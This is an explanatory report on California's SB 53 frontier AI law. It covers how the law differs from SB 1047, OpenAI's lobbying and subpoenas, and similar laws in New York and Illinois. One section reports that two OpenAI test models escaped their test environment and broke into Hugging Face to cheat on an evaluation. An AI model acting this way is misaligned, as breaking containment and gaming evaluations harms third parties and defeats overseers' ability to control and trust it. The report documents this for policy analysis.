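While Congress debated, California passed the kind of law that Kwon had wanted to leave to the federal government. Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It took effect on 1 January 2026. OpenAI did not support the bill before Newsom signed it, but has since endorsed the law, backed similar ones in other states and asked California to make its law stricter.

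### A second bill

The experts Newsom appointed after the veto published their final report on 17 June 2025. They recommended a "trust, but verify" approach without endorsing a particular bill, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. On 9 July Wiener rewrote SB 53, until then a small bill on whistleblowers and public computing, to follow their advice (Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The Senate gave the bill final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan).

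Industry resisted SB 53 less than it had resisted SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic backed SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce had said that no amendment could fix SB 1047, but it opposed SB 53 only "unless amended", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of 11 September.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

SB 53 kept three main parts of SB 1047: published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The table compares the two bills, using the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*.

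| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations costing over $100 million | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm in question | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
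| Safety plan | Published, and good enough to show reasonable care | Published, and followed, with no test of how good it is |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk was unreasonable | No ban |
| Full shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
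| Protected whistleblowers | All employees, contractors and advisers | Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents |
| Penalties | 10 to 30 percent of the computing cost, only after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm |

SB 53 also dropped the duty to put safeguards in place before training, the checks on customers of computing clusters, and the Board of Frontier Models. Wiener's office stressed that the bill created no new liability for harms caused by AI systems. The idea of reasonable care remains only in the legislature's statement of intent, which says safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

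Late amendments made the bill lighter still. The committee's analysis lists the removal of independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* still lists them as protected. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the narrower protections. The criticism is fair, because an engineer outside the safety team may be the first to notice a problem. Such an engineer can still use California's general whistleblower law, but that law covers reports of illegal conduct, and the 2024 open letter had objected that many AI risks involve nothing illegal.

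SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, because a company can be fined for breaking its own safety plan even if no harm or imminent threat follows. But the fine is small. It applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of a company's annual revenue.

Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 is also hard to reconcile with his veto message on SB 1047. His main objection to SB 1047 was that it selected models by size and cost and so missed small, specialised ones. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold, adds a revenue test, and covers only general-purpose models, so it excludes a model trained purely on biological data, however large. He may have minded the threshold less in a law that mainly requires disclosure. But if the threshold had been his real reason for the 2024 veto, he should have vetoed SB 53 too.

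From 2027, the law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), two Carnegie Endowment researchers, noted in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek fell below the threshold, although federal testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. Singer had been a lead writer of the report on which Wiener based the bill.

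### OpenAI's letter of August 2025

On 11 August 2025, a month after Wiener expanded the bill, Chris Lehane wrote to Newsom on OpenAI's behalf. His letter, Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, never mentioned SB 53. It asked California to treat a developer as compliant with the state's requirements if the developer had done either of two things:

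- signed a "parallel regulatory framework" such as the European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps companies show they are meeting the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models;
- entered into a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI.

OpenAI would have qualified immediately because it already worked with CAISI and had announced the week before that it would sign the European code.

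Part of the letter repeated Kwon's 2024 arguments. Lehane wrote that federal and international bodies could carry out tests that "a state simply cannot do", because the tests require sensitive information and national security expertise. He warned that Chinese companies would benefit if state rules burdened their American competitors. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) counted about 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures. It compared a badly designed state law to the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, which it blamed for making housing much harder to build.

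Lehane's request was a real shift from OpenAI's flat opposition in 2024. Kwon had wanted states to leave frontier safety alone, whereas Lehane accepted that California might have requirements and asked for another way to meet them. He also offered to be the first to sign a "California Approach". Companies can reasonably argue that they shouldn't have to report the same thing to three governments.

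How much the state would have given up depends on which of the two routes a company took. The European code is backed by a binding law and covers many of the same subjects as SB 53. But as Wiener's office pointed out, companies disclose their safety plans privately under the European rules, so Californians would have lost the public documents that SB 53 was meant to provide. The federal route offered far less, because an agreement with CAISI was voluntary and a company could negotiate its terms. Neither route would have given California employees the bill's whistleblower rights.

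Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called the proposal a free pass to ignore the state's regulations. It quoted Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, who said it was "very disingenuous" of the company to present itself as championing federal leadership and harmony with Europe.

The final law contains a much narrower version of the idea, limited to incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer may then follow the federal standard instead, but breaking it counts as breaking SB 53. Neither a private agreement nor the European code would qualify. It is unclear whether OpenAI's letter influenced this provision.

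### The subpoenas to Encode

OpenAI was also in a dispute with one of the bill's sponsors that summer. Encode, formerly Encode Justice, a nonprofit with three full-time employees, had sponsored both of Wiener's bills and filed a brief supporting some of Elon Musk's arguments in his lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring. In August a sheriff's deputy served OpenAI's subpoena on Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

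Calvin made the matter public on 10 October, after Newsom had signed the bill. He told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, that OpenAI had asked for all his private communications about SB 53. He accused the company of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Encode refused to hand over any documents, saying Musk did not fund it. Calvin said OpenAI did not pursue the matter.

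Jason Kwon, who had signed the 2024 letter, responded for OpenAI, writing that Encode's support for Musk and its lack of full disclosure about its funding raised "legitimate questions about what is going on", and that subpoenas were a standard part of litigation. He said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest.

Kwon's explanation accounts for part of what OpenAI did. Encode had taken a side in the lawsuit, and a party to a case may reasonably ask who funds the other side's supporters. But the explanation does not show why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a state bill that was then before the legislature. Such a demand is a burden for an organisation with three employees.

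Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great" and urged the company to engage with its critics more constructively. The Midas Project, another small watchdog group, had also received a subpoena. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring.

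Calvin also objected to a LinkedIn post in which Lehane said OpenAI had "worked to improve" SB 53. The August letter supports his objection, since the change it proposed would have exempted OpenAI from most of the law.

### From the signing to "reverse federalism"

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had not endorsed SB 53 but, when Newsom signed it, said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures*, in Becker's Hospital Review, cites a Politico report that OpenAI had not publicly opposed the bill either. Lehane wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, which is accurate only for the period after it became law.

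OpenAI supported New York's law at a similar stage. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the New York legislature passed it in June 2025, was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to bring it into line with California's law. The agreed version dropped the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and set up an office to oversee developers. The law is due to apply from January 2027. OpenAI welcomed this version while the super PAC that its president funded was campaigning against Alex Bores, one of the bill's two sponsors.

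Illinois went further with a law enacted on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether a company has kept to its own safety framework, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026). OpenAI supported this law too, along with the audits proposed in a Massachusetts bill.

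In July 2026 Lehane explained the policy behind these endorsements. He wrote that if states passed laws that mirrored one another, they could create a national standard in practice, which Congress could later adopt. He listed three elements states should share: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned against adding much more, because "policy creep" would bring back the patchwork.

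This answers the patchwork problem better than Kwon did in 2024, when he treated state laws as bound to diverge. Experience so far supports it. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* found that the three laws had nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement. Levi and colleagues still called them part of an "emerging patchwork", and a company must track different deadlines and regulators. But a developer that reports incidents within 72 hours and hires an auditor will have dealt with the largest differences. Three states are a small sample, and their laws match partly because Hochul insisted on it.

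### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

OpenAI faced the first public accusation of violating SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, meaning it might help someone cause serious harm through cyberattacks.

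At that level, the framework requires special safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. If so, the company had broken the law, because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". The company said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), which it said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

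The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure about autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. Calvin, who had read the documents, did not find the wording ambiguous.

A good-faith mistake might not be a complete defence. SB 53 excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. However, a court would have to interpret the framework before finding a violation, and unclear wording would help OpenAI. The company could have avoided the problem by changing the framework first, since the law allows this if the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Johnston called the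 episode "especially embarrassing" because the law demands so little.

The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Anthropic had worried in 2024 about this kind of dispute over ambiguous wording. Under SB 1047, an independent auditor would have examined OpenAI's compliance that year, but under SB 53 the public had to rely on a watchdog reading the company's documents from outside.

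### The Hugging Face break-in

The law did not cover a more serious event in July 2026. Two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, Politico reported that no disclosure rule required this.

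Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts without an injury, but only if it materially raises the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Singer and Phillips-Robins warned in 2025 that this high threshold could leave governments without the information they needed.

SB 1047 would have been more likely to cover the break-in, because it could require a company to report an incident even if no one was hurt. OpenAI could still have argued that the break-in did not meet the bill's requirement that an incident demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm.

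On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct such as breaking into another organisation's systems, and to maintain stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Lehane later added that companies should have to notify victims promptly in writing. OpenAI was asking the state to regulate the period before release, which SB 1047 would have done and SB 53 mostly does not.

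Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who thought such rules could protect OpenAI by raising smaller rivals' costs. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that early-stage companies often cannot absorb compliance costs. But SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the rules would hinder start-ups only if the legislature extended them to smaller companies. Kimura also accepted that the protections might be necessary.

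Calvin welcomed the request because policymakers were still surprised that a model could be dangerous before its release. He called OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny". The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and the four California bills OpenAI endorsed soon afterwards dealt with other subjects.

### The auditing laws of September 2026

OpenAI announced those endorsements on 9 September. Two of the bills concerned auditing, one set safeguards for children who use companion chatbots, and one required companies that make synthetic DNA to follow federal screening standards. The chatbot bill followed a January agreement between OpenAI and the child safety group Common Sense Media to merge their rival ballot proposals (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026)). Lehane admitted that OpenAI had declined to endorse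 some of the four bills before and said it changed its mind because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that Newsom signed the two auditing bills the same day. SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to designate independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks, using criteria it must write by 1 January 2028. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets rules on their independence and openness. Unlike the Illinois law, neither requires frontier developers to hire an auditor.

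California is slowly rebuilding part of SB 1047 in a different order. The 2024 bill would have started audits before the state's rules for auditors were due. Under the new sequence, standards will exist before anyone must meet them, which addresses Amodei's complaint that SB 1047's auditing rules were ambiguous. However, California's largest developers may go for years without an audit under state law.

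Lehane still said OpenAI would prefer Congress to require independent assessments. But the company now accepts state rules while it waits, as Wiener proposed in 2024.

### Did companies leave?

The best-documented talk of an AI company leaving California was about corporate restructuring rather than SB 53. In September 2025, while the legislature was finishing that bill, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving if the state blocked the company's conversion to a for-profit structure. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*, $19 billion of funding was at stake. OpenAI replied that it was proud to be based in California and had "no plans to leave", according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025).

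OpenAI completed a modified restructuring that autumn and, as part of its negotiations with California's Attorney General, committed to staying in the state. The episode suggests that a company might consider moving if a regulator threatened its finances or ownership. SB 53 threatens neither. Because OpenAI had promised to stay, it would probably have stayed whatever it thought of the law, so it is a poor test of the 2024 warning.

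It is unclear whether any other AI company has left California, or withheld a model there, because of SB 53. OpenAI did neither. It released GPT-5.3-Codex about five weeks after the law took effect and argued about whether it had complied. In August 2026 it paused some internal work on a later model, Astra, until it had stronger security controls, but it attributed the pause to its own risk threshold. Less visible decisions, such as choosing to start a company in Austin instead of San Francisco, are harder to trace because founders rarely say which law was responsible.

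Economic figures cannot settle the question yet. When Newsom signed the bill, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) repeated the count of leading AI companies from his veto message and added two figures:

- 15.7 percent of American AI job postings in 2024 were in California, against 8.8 percent in Texas and 5.8 percent in New York;
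- more than half of the world's venture funding for AI start-ups in 2024 went to the San Francisco Bay Area.

All of these describe California before the law, so they are useful mainly as a baseline. The job figures come from Stanford's AI Index, whose 2025 edition covered 2024, so the first edition to cover a full year under SB 53 should appear in 2027. Even then, a fall in California's share could reflect housing costs or cheaper electricity elsewhere, and the AI boom could hide the loss of a few companies that left because of the law.

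### Why SB 53 is only a partial test

If California's AI industry turns out to have stayed in the state, that will count against the broadest form of the 2024 warning, that any state law on frontier safety would drive companies out. It will be much weaker evidence about SB 1047. SB 53 mostly requires large companies to write down, publish and follow plans that many of them already had, at a cost that is trivial compared with that of training a model. OpenAI worried in its August 2025 letter that "a liability regime" would push small developers out of California, but SB 53 does not create one.

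Lofgren feared that developers of open-weight models would stop publishing them, or move, because SB 1047 would have made them liable for what other people did with modified copies. SB 53 contains no such liability, so these developers' behaviour since January 2026 cannot show whether she was right.

Companies also have less reason to leave California than they would have had in 2024. PYMNTS reported at the time that Wiener answered Kwon by saying a move would not free a company from SB 1047. That answer also applies to SB 53, because both define a developer by the model it trains and do not mention where the company is based. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, so a company that moved to either state would face much the same rules. Kwon and Lofgren had imagined California acting alone, which might have made a move more attractive.

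SB 53 omitted the three parts of SB 1047 most likely to make a developer leave California or hold back a model: the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the duty to be able to shut a model down, and the exposure to damages. New York also removed a release ban from its own law before that law took effect.
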